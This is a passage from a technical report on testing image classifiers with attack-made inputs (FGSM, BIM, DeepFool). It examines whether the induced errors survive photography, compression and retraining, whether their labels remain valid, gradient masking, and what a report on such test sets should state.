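FGSM's misclassifications survived more often than BIM's in every row, and survival generally improved with larger budgets for both attacks. The figures for random images are rough, because only about half of the 102 images at a budget of 16 qualified for the calculation. Their standard errors are about 5 percentage points for FGSM and 7 for BIM, so the 28-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

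Selecting inputs that were misclassified with high confidence lowered the destruction rate for FGSM and raised it for BIM at all four perturbation budgets. Kurakin and colleagues hadn't expected this. They suggest that BIM often reaches high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", combinations of pixel values that work only together and that a camera doesn't reproduce exactly.

An error made with high confidence may still disappear when the image changes, because confidence is measured on one exact image and durability depends on how much of the attack's effect remains after the change. As an invented example, suppose a seed has a margin of 4, and a photograph preserves coarse patterns but erases fine ones. FGSM lowers the margin by 8, with 6 of that coming from coarse patterns. BIM lowers it by 12, with only 3 coming from coarse patterns. Before the photograph, the margins are −4 and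 −8, so both images are misclassified, BIM's more confidently. Afterwards they are −2 and 1, so only FGSM's image is still misclassified. Selecting BIM's most confident errors could similarly select the ones that depend most on fine detail.

At a perturbation budget of 16, the model misclassified 40% of the photographs in BIM's confident series, compared with 51% in its random series, even though it had misclassified every digital image in the confident series.

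Photographing also causes some errors by itself. In FGSM's confident series at a budget of 16, the model misclassified 18% of the photographs of unaltered images, all of which it had classified correctly in digital form. For BIM, it misclassified 7%. Some of FGSM's surviving errors might therefore have occurred without an attack, but this effect is too small to explain the difference between 5.1% and 60.0%. A tester can check for such errors by applying the same transformation to the seed.

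### Cropping, compression and other changes

Kurakin and colleagues also applied transformations, one at a time, to 1,000 images attacked with a budget of 16. Changing brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the misclassifications produced by FGSM and BIM. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. So a tester who saves attacked images as JPEG files may lose many misclassifications that would have survived rounding alone.

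Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) included DeepFool in a similar comparison in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*. They wanted to defend models, so they counted a restored label as a success. They attacked a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, transformed the images and measured accuracy. Averaging the predictions over 30 random crops gave the correct class for 40–60% of attacked images, compared with 76% accuracy on ordinary ones. Accuracy on attacked images was 30–40% with *total variation minimization*, which keeps a random selection of pixels and rebuilds the rest as smoothly as possible, and with *quilting*, which rebuilds the image from small patches of unattacked images.

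In another experiment, the researchers trained a separate ResNet-50 for each transformation and attacked those networks. They computed the attacks without taking the transformation into account and applied it afterwards.

| Attack | Accuracy with cropping | Accuracy with total variation | Accuracy with quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| Iterative FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
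| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |

FGSM reduced accuracy the most under total variation minimization and the least under the other two defences. Because these results are accuracies, not destruction rates, they also count images on which the attack had failed from the start. This probably overstates how well the defences worked against FGSM, which had failed on 10–20% of images in the first experiment.

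DeepFool's errors appear about as durable as iterative FGSM's here, but Guo and colleagues had enlarged DeepFool's steps until the average change had a relative L2 size of 0.06, to match the other attacks. In the original DeepFool experiments, changes less than a twentieth as large were enough to cause misclassification on ImageNet. The comparison therefore suggests that ordinary DeepFool errors are fragile mainly because the changes are so small. It doesn't show how many of those errors would survive a crop.

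Morimoto and colleagues recently reported how often each transformation restored the correct label to inputs that FGSM, BIM and Carlini-Wagner had caused a small CIFAR-10 network to misclassify.

| Transformation | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 9.3% | 5.1% | 40.4% |
| Blur | 27.9% | 32.2% | 27.7% |
| Replacing random pixels with black | 19.0% | 18.0% | 25.0% |
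| Denoising network | 45.5% | 61.7% | 73.1% |

Only the denoising network made BIM's errors clearly easier to undo than FGSM's. The comparison's JPEG result for BIM is far below the highest rates in Kurakin's experiment, but I wouldn't read it as proof that BIM's errors are durable. An error can remain because the transformation damages a 32 × 32 picture so badly that the model would misclassify the seed too, and the comparison didn't include a check for this.

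Other measurements in the same study suggest that the errors were fragile. Morimoto and colleagues applied DeepFool to attacked CIFAR-10 images to push them out of the wrong class. This restored the correct label for over 99% of the errors from FGSM, BIM and DeepFool. The second change had a mean L2 size of 0.0032 for FGSM's images, 0.0005 for BIM's and 0.0030 for DeepFool's, at most 2% of the original change. With these settings, even FGSM's and BIM's images were therefore very close to the boundary. However, the direction of the second change matters, and blur or compression will rarely push an image straight back.

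### Transfer to other models

An input *transfers* if a second model also misclassifies it. Security researchers study transfer because an attacker may not have access to the target model. For a tester, the second model is usually the next version of the first.

The closest available evidence on retraining comes from Ravikumar, Kodge and colleagues (2020), in *TREND*. They trained networks with the same architecture and data but different random seeds, attacked one and tested the images on another. They used only images that both networks had classified correctly. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet18, trained with either of two common algorithms, SGD and Adam:

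| Attack | SGD, mean L2 size | SGD, transferred | Adam, mean L2 size | Adam, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 8/255 | 1.41 | 89.9% | 1.43 | 98.2% |
| DeepFool | 0.41 | 5.5% | 0.28 | 3.7% |
| Carlini-Wagner, no required gap | 0.18 | 3.9% | 0.14 | 3.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, logit gap of 30 | 0.99 | 82.9% | 0.27 | 25.1% |

Across three architectures, two datasets and both training algorithms, 49–98% of PGD's errors transferred to a second network, compared with 1.5–16% of DeepFool's. Ravikumar and colleagues explain that DeepFool and the default Carlini-Wagner attack find low-confidence errors tailored to one network. The second network's boundary is in a slightly different place, so an input just past the first network's boundary is often still on the correct side of the second's.

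However, an input that one network misclassifies with high confidence may not fool another. A logit gap of 30 means near-certainty on either ResNet18, but 83% of Carlini-Wagner errors with that gap transferred with SGD training and 25% with Adam. The attack needed a much smaller change to reach that gap on the Adam-trained network. As with the photographs, a confident error can depend on details of one model and one exact image.

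Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the better a method fools the model it attacks, the worse its images might transfer to other models. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) later reported that iterative FGSM fooled other ImageNet networks less often as its iterations increased from 1 to 10, and attributed this to overfitting to the attacked model. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet networks and also found that FGSM generally transferred at least as well as its iterative version.

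*Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) challenges that view. With enough iterations, iterative FGSM transferred better than FGSM, and transfer rose with the L2 size of the change. The older and newer results may be compatible, because iterative FGSM can make a smaller total change than FGSM when it lacks the spare steps described in the BIM section, and extra iterations at the same step size remove that limitation. Ravikumar's PGD had plenty of spare steps, with 40 iterations of 0.01 inside a budget of about 0.031, which is consistent with its high transfer rate.

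### Reusing a test set after retraining

Based on Ravikumar's figures, if a team retrained the SGD-trained ResNet18 and changed only the random seed, about 55 of 1,000 DeepFool inputs would still be misclassified. If the team used the old inputs as a regression test, it might report that the new model had fixed 94% of the errors, although the training hadn't improved. With PGD's inputs, the apparent improvement would be only about 10%. Full-budget BIM should behave much like PGD if it has enough iterations, but the experiment didn't include it.

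A tester can retrain the old version with a new random seed to measure how many errors disappear without any other change. Only a larger reduction is evidence that the new version is better on these inputs. Even then, the new version may not have fewer errors near these inputs, because the attack searched around the old model's decision boundary.

Fine-tuning the existing weights probably leaves more of the inputs misclassified than training from scratch does, because the decision boundary is likely to move less. Ravikumar's experiment doesn't cover fine-tuning.

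The true labels remain valid after retraining, so testers can check an old set by running the new model once on each input, without relabelling. The inputs that the new model still misclassifies may be too few, or too unlike the original mixture, to compare prioritizers again. Testers should therefore keep the seeds, their labels and the exact attack settings, and generate a new set for each new model.

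## How far attack-made errors stand for errors in use

Each input in a test set made with FGSM, BIM or DeepFool keeps the label of the seed it was made from, and none of the attacks checks that the label still fits. Even if the label is correct, the model's errors on these inputs may differ from *natural errors*, the ones it makes on unaltered inputs.

### Whether the label survives

Errors made with large perturbation budgets may not stand for errors in use. In the Inception v3 experiment, FGSM made photographs unrecognisable at such budgets, but Kurakin and colleagues found that BIM's finer changes left the pictures intact even at higher budgets.

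In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) asked 220 people on a crowdsourcing site to judge whether generated inputs were valid. They call an input *valid* if a person can confidently give it some label from the task's list. A valid input may still have the wrong label. For example, if an altered 5 now looks like a clear 6, it is a valid digit, but a model that answers "6" has made no error.

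They compared five test generators:

- DeepXplore changes pixels directly, for example by brightening the whole image or adding a patch of noise.
- DLFuzz adds noise that makes an error more likely.
- Sinvad and Feature Perturbations work inside a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data.
- DeepJanus bends the outlines of digits.

DLFuzz is the closest of these tools to FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, which are not among them. Each tool made 100 images for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all meant to show a 5, and 20 for ImageNet, all meant to show a pizza. Two people judged each image, and the researchers discarded those on which the two disagreed. In the table, "label kept" is a share of the valid images.

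| Generator | MNIST valid | MNIST label kept | SVHN valid | SVHN label kept | ImageNet valid | ImageNet label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

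DLFuzz's labels mostly stayed correct on MNIST and ImageNet, but on SVHN human judges did not see the labelled 5 in half of its valid images. SVHN's images of house numbers are small and blurry and sometimes include a neighbouring digit, so people might have misread some of the seeds too. Testers running a similar check should include unaltered seeds to measure how often people misread them.

DeepXplore and DLFuzz don't limit the total change to an input, so small alterations can add up. Riccio and Tonella recommend limiting the distance from the original input (the seed), which FGSM and BIM already do.

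Even when an attack stays within a conventional limit, an image's original label may no longer fit. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, ran a small human study on CIFAR-10 images attacked with a budget of 8/255. They estimate that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked images, and their model misclassified 26%. If the misclassified images included all those whose labels no longer fit, nearly two fifths of the model's apparent errors weren't errors.

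That model had been heavily trained on attacked images, and the researchers cite earlier work in which attacks on such models fooled people more easily. Images made by attacking an ordinary network, with the same limit on how much each image can change, probably still match their original labels more often.

The L2 size of a change is also a poor guide to how readable an image remains. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, made large changes to CIFAR-10 images while keeping the attacked model's answer correct. At an L2 size of about 16, that model was still right every time, with a confidence near 1, but a second network not used in the attack recognised only 49% of the images. With random noise of the same L2 size, the second network recognised about 15%. This network was a stand-in for people, and the human pilot had only five participants. Still, the result suggests that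 a model's correct answer is not reliable evidence that the picture is readable.

### Checking labels without checking every image

Automated validators can screen images, but the two that Riccio and Tonella tested don't check whether the label has changed. Both learn to compress and rebuild the training images, then reject any new image they rebuild badly. On MNIST, one of them rejected more than half of DLFuzz's images, although people had found all of them valid. Real MNIST digits have a pure black background, to which DLFuzz had added faint noise. On ImageNet, both validators accepted every image, including the 40% of Sinvad's images that people called meaningless.

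Having people label a random sample is more reliable and takes little effort. If they check 100 errors and every label still fits, the true share of bad labels is probably below 3%, because a share of 3% would produce a sample with no bad labels less than 5% of the time.

### Confidence and closeness to the training data

Natural errors vary more in confidence than the errors from a single attack. In the VGG16 experiment by Capelli and colleagues, the share of natural errors that passed the confidence threshold was between the shares for DeepFool and BIM errors. A mixture of 73% BIM errors and 27% DeepFool errors would pass that threshold at the same rate as the natural errors, but could pass at a different rate at any other threshold.

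An attack-made error always has a correctly classified image nearby, its seed. A natural error may not, for example when it shows an object from an angle that is rare in the training data, or a garment that people would also struggle to name. If no seed shows a coat from behind, no small change to the seeds will produce one. Riccio and Tonella make this point about all methods that alter pixels. They suggest creating new images with a generative model, checking them, and then attacking those.

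Attacks can add features that ordinary images lack, such as noise on MNIST's black background. A tool that examines pixels or layers can therefore flag an attack-made error as unlike any training image, even when the error is too close to its seed to show anything new about the subject of the picture.

### Which classes the model confuses

The resemblance to natural errors is better here. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly and attacked them with PGD and Carlini-Wagner. They then studied 289,244 cases in which an image made by attacking one network also fooled another. In 71% of the cases, the second network chose a class that had been among its top five for the unaltered photograph. (The paper also gives a count, which works out at 75%.)

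Many of the wrong classes were closely related to the right one. The last column below shows how often this would happen if the network picked a wrong class at random.

| Seed shows | Classes in the group | Error stays in the group | Expected at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog or other canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Cat or other feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |

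Mistaking one dog breed for another, an error that Kurakin and colleagues called uninteresting, is typical of untargeted attacks. Such errors can also take up more of a test set than the tester intended. Canines, for example, made up 13% of the seeds but 18% of the successful cases.

Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign. The answer depends on what the tester's model is for. An image network could plausibly confuse similar breeds without an attack, so these errors may represent natural ones fairly well in this respect. The study can't confirm this because it excluded every photograph that any of the networks had misclassified. A tester can compare the most common confusions in the attacked set with those in the ordinary test set, provided the model makes enough natural errors for the comparison.

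### Whether a tool that finds one kind finds the other

Neuron coverage is the best-studied case. Researchers proposed several versions of it and tested most of them on attacked images. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that the reported success came from searching for attacks, and that high coverage had little to do with it. (This is a different group from the one that developed DuFP.)

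*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises their reasoning that coverage may be too coarse for attack-made errors and too fine for natural ones. For example, one version of coverage divides each network unit's normal output range into 1,000 sections and counts those a test set reaches. An attack can find errors almost anywhere, so reaching a section once gives little information about the errors still in it. Natural errors are too rare to fill the sections. The LeNet-5 from this report's first section makes 82 errors on the MNIST test set, so they can reach at most 82 of any unit's 1,000 sections.

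In their first experiments with natural inputs, Li, Ma and colleagues found no correlation between a test set's coverage and its number of errors. Their paper was short and preliminary, but larger studies suggest the same. In *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021) tested five networks on natural inputs from four datasets. They counted each group of similar errors as one fault, reasoning that many errors share a cause, and found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

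A measure called *geometric diversity* did. It uses a separate, pre-trained network to describe each image by a list of features. If $V$ is the table with one row of features per image, the diversity of the set is

$$G = \det(VV^{T}),$$

the squared volume of the shape that the rows span. Two identical images make the volume zero, and very different images make it large. The measure doesn't need the model under test at all, so it can't mistake sensitivity to an attack on that model for an ability to find faults.

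Their way of counting would also help with sets of attack-made inputs. A model may misclassify a thousand altered images of coats as shirts because of one weakness, so a tool that finds all thousand hasn't necessarily found more weaknesses than a tool that finds ten.

Chen and colleagues questioned whether coverage works even on attacked inputs. Using nine pairs of datasets and models, they built hundreds of test sets of the same size with different shares of attacked images. Neuron coverage was generally at most weakly correlated with the share of attacked inputs or the share of errors. *Surprise coverage*, which measures how much the network's behavior on a test input differs from its behavior on the training data, did better. One version was at least moderately correlated for more than half of the pairs.

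*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) claims to refute the finding of no correlation, but its measure compares combinations of values in two data sets and does not involve the network's units. The paper acknowledges that the criticism may be right about two neuron-based measures. Its result is a reason to try other kinds of coverage, but it does not refute the case against neuron coverage.

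Success on attack-made errors is therefore weak evidence of success on natural ones. On Fashion-MNIST, for example, neuron coverage did badly as a prioritizer on ordinary images but well on attacked ones. If a tool is meant to find natural errors, its evaluation should include some, even if there are only a few hundred.

### When attack-made errors matter for their own sake

This objection is much weaker in security testing. People who send spam or malware have a reason to alter their inputs until a filter lets them through, so an attack-made error is itself the failure the tester is looking for. Riccio and Tonella consider pixel-level changes more relevant to security than to functional testing, since such changes rarely occur in use unless a camera malfunctions.

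A security tester still has to check whether an attacker could deliver the input. An error that disappears when the image is saved does not threaten a system that reads ordinary image files. More importantly, an attacker can choose a stronger method than FGSM, BIM or DeepFool. This matters most when a model has been trained to resist attacks.

### Models trained to resist attacks

*Adversarial training* adds attacked inputs to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues minimised the average of two losses, one on the ordinary image and one on its FGSM version:

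$$\tilde{J} = \tfrac{1}{2}J(x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}J\big(x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y)),\, y\big).$$

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes training a maxout network on FGSM images that were recomputed as the weights changed, so the network always trained against attacks on its current version. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this cut its error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. A network trained on images with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel still had an error rate of 86.2% under FGSM, so the benefit came from changing pixels in the direction given by the gradient.

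For a tester with 10,000 images, the number of errors would fall from about 8,940 to 1,790. The average confidence of the remaining errors would be 81.4%, compared with 97.6% before. A prioritizer that relies on confidence could do better on the second set simply because those errors have lower confidence.

FGSM images made by attacking the original network produced a 19.6% error rate in the trained network, slightly higher than the 17.9% from images made with the trained network's own gradients. This suggests caution about the 17.9%, because direct access to a model should make an attack stronger. If images made on another network work better, the model's own gradients have probably become a poor guide to its errors.

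### Gradient masking

*Gradient masking* occurs when errors remain close to the seeds but an attack can no longer find them by following the gradient. Multiplying the toy classifier's logits by 100 gives an extreme example. Every prediction stays the same, but at the seed the margin rises from 4 to 400 and the gradient of the loss shrinks to about $10^{-171}$, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM and BIM leave the seed unchanged and find no errors at any budget, even though the model still misclassifies the point (0.6, 0).

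DeepFool works on this version if it uses logits. The score gap and its gradient both grow 100-fold, so the steps don't change and DeepFool ends at the same point as before. But the margin there is now −7.5 instead of −0.075, and the confidence in the wrong class is above 0.999. DeepFool would fail as well if it used softmax probabilities instead.

Other kinds of masking stop all three attacks. If a model rounds each input value to the nearest tenth before classifying, small changes usually don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. FGSM and BIM then have no direction to move in, and DeepFool divides by zero.

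Real defences have failed in this way and others. Brendel and colleagues list poor settings, too few steps and masked gradients as reasons an attack may miss nearby errors. They also give the accuracy that developers claimed for their defended models under attack and the lowest accuracy that outside researchers had found by 2019.

| Defence and data | Limit on the change | Accuracy claimed | Lowest outside result |
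|---|---|---|---|
| Training on PGD images, MNIST | 0.3 per pixel | 89.62% | 88.42% |
| Training on PGD images, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 47.04% | 44.71% |
| Distillation, MNIST | 112 pixels | 99.06% | 3.6% |
| Logit pairing, reduced ImageNet | 16/255 per value | 27.9% | 0.6% |

Distillation trains a network with a raised softmax temperature, and its logits become very large once the temperature returns to normal, much as in the toy example. The two models trained on PGD images lost only a little accuracy in outside tests, so adversarial training can produce real resistance.

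FGSM, BIM and DeepFool can show that a model is weak but not that it is robust. If FGSM leaves 82.1% of images correctly classified, as it did on Goodfellow's adversarially trained network, then accuracy under the worst change within the same size limit is at most 82.1% and could be far lower.

A tester who finds few errors can check for gradient masking in several ways. BIM with many steps and a budget as large as the whole pixel range should succeed on nearly every seed, because it can turn the image into any other. If it doesn't, the attack isn't working properly. Images made by attacking a similar, undefended model shouldn't work better than direct attacks. An attack such as Boundary Attack++ uses only the model's output labels, not its gradients, so masking can't stop it in the same way.

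### Which attacks support a claim of robustness

The usual minimum test of an image classifier's robustness is AutoAttack. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary, as DeepFool does, and the fourth changes random squares of the image without using gradients. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack was the standard in 2024, when Bartoldson and colleagues used it, and it probably remains so in 2025 and 2026 for changes limited by the L-infinity or L2 norm.

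Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best accuracy on ordinary images is close to 100%. They also note that 40-step PGD with a logit-based loss typically gives an accuracy only about one point higher than AutoAttack and takes much less compute, which makes it a reasonable choice during development, at least for adversarially trained models like theirs.

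AutoAttack is a fixed procedure, so a defence can defeat it without being robust. A serious claim of robustness therefore also needs an *adaptive attack*, one designed with knowledge of the particular defence. In Borji's experiments, a detector that examined the network's features flagged all his altered images until he changed the attack to take the detector into account. The new images evaded the detector, and the attack succeeded as often as before.

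### What to report about a test set

A report on an attack-made test set should state at least the following.

| Item | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|
| Seed filter: whether every seed was correctly classified | Crediting the attack with errors the model already made |
| Budget, norm and pixel scale, plus step size and iterations for BIM | Treating two sets as equally strong because both say "BIM, 8/255" |
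| Stopping rule | Expecting errors near the boundary from full-budget BIM |
| Overshoot | Taking DeepFool's low confidence for a fixed property of the method |
| Library, version and any defaults left in place | Blaming or praising the model for what an implementation did |
| Success rate among correctly classified seeds | Reading the set's error rate as the model's failure rate in use |
| Share of each attack among the errors | Applying a score for the mixture to every attack in it |
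| Distribution of confidence for each attack | Judging a prioritizer or detector without knowing how easy its task was |

Each attack's share should be calculated from the number of errors it produces, since attacks succeed at different rates. If BIM and DeepFool each start from 500 seeds, and BIM succeeds on 95% of them and DeepFool on 50%, BIM produces 475 of the 725 errors, or 66%.

Average confidence can be misleading. If half the errors have a confidence of 0.52 and half have 0.99, the mean is 0.755, but no error has a confidence close to that. A histogram of confidence for each attack avoids this problem.

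The report should also give the number of images people checked, how many of those no longer matched their label, and whether the images were still misclassified after being saved and reloaded. If the tool under evaluation is meant for ordinary use, the report should show its score on natural errors beside its score on the attacked set, along with the number of natural errors used to calculate it.
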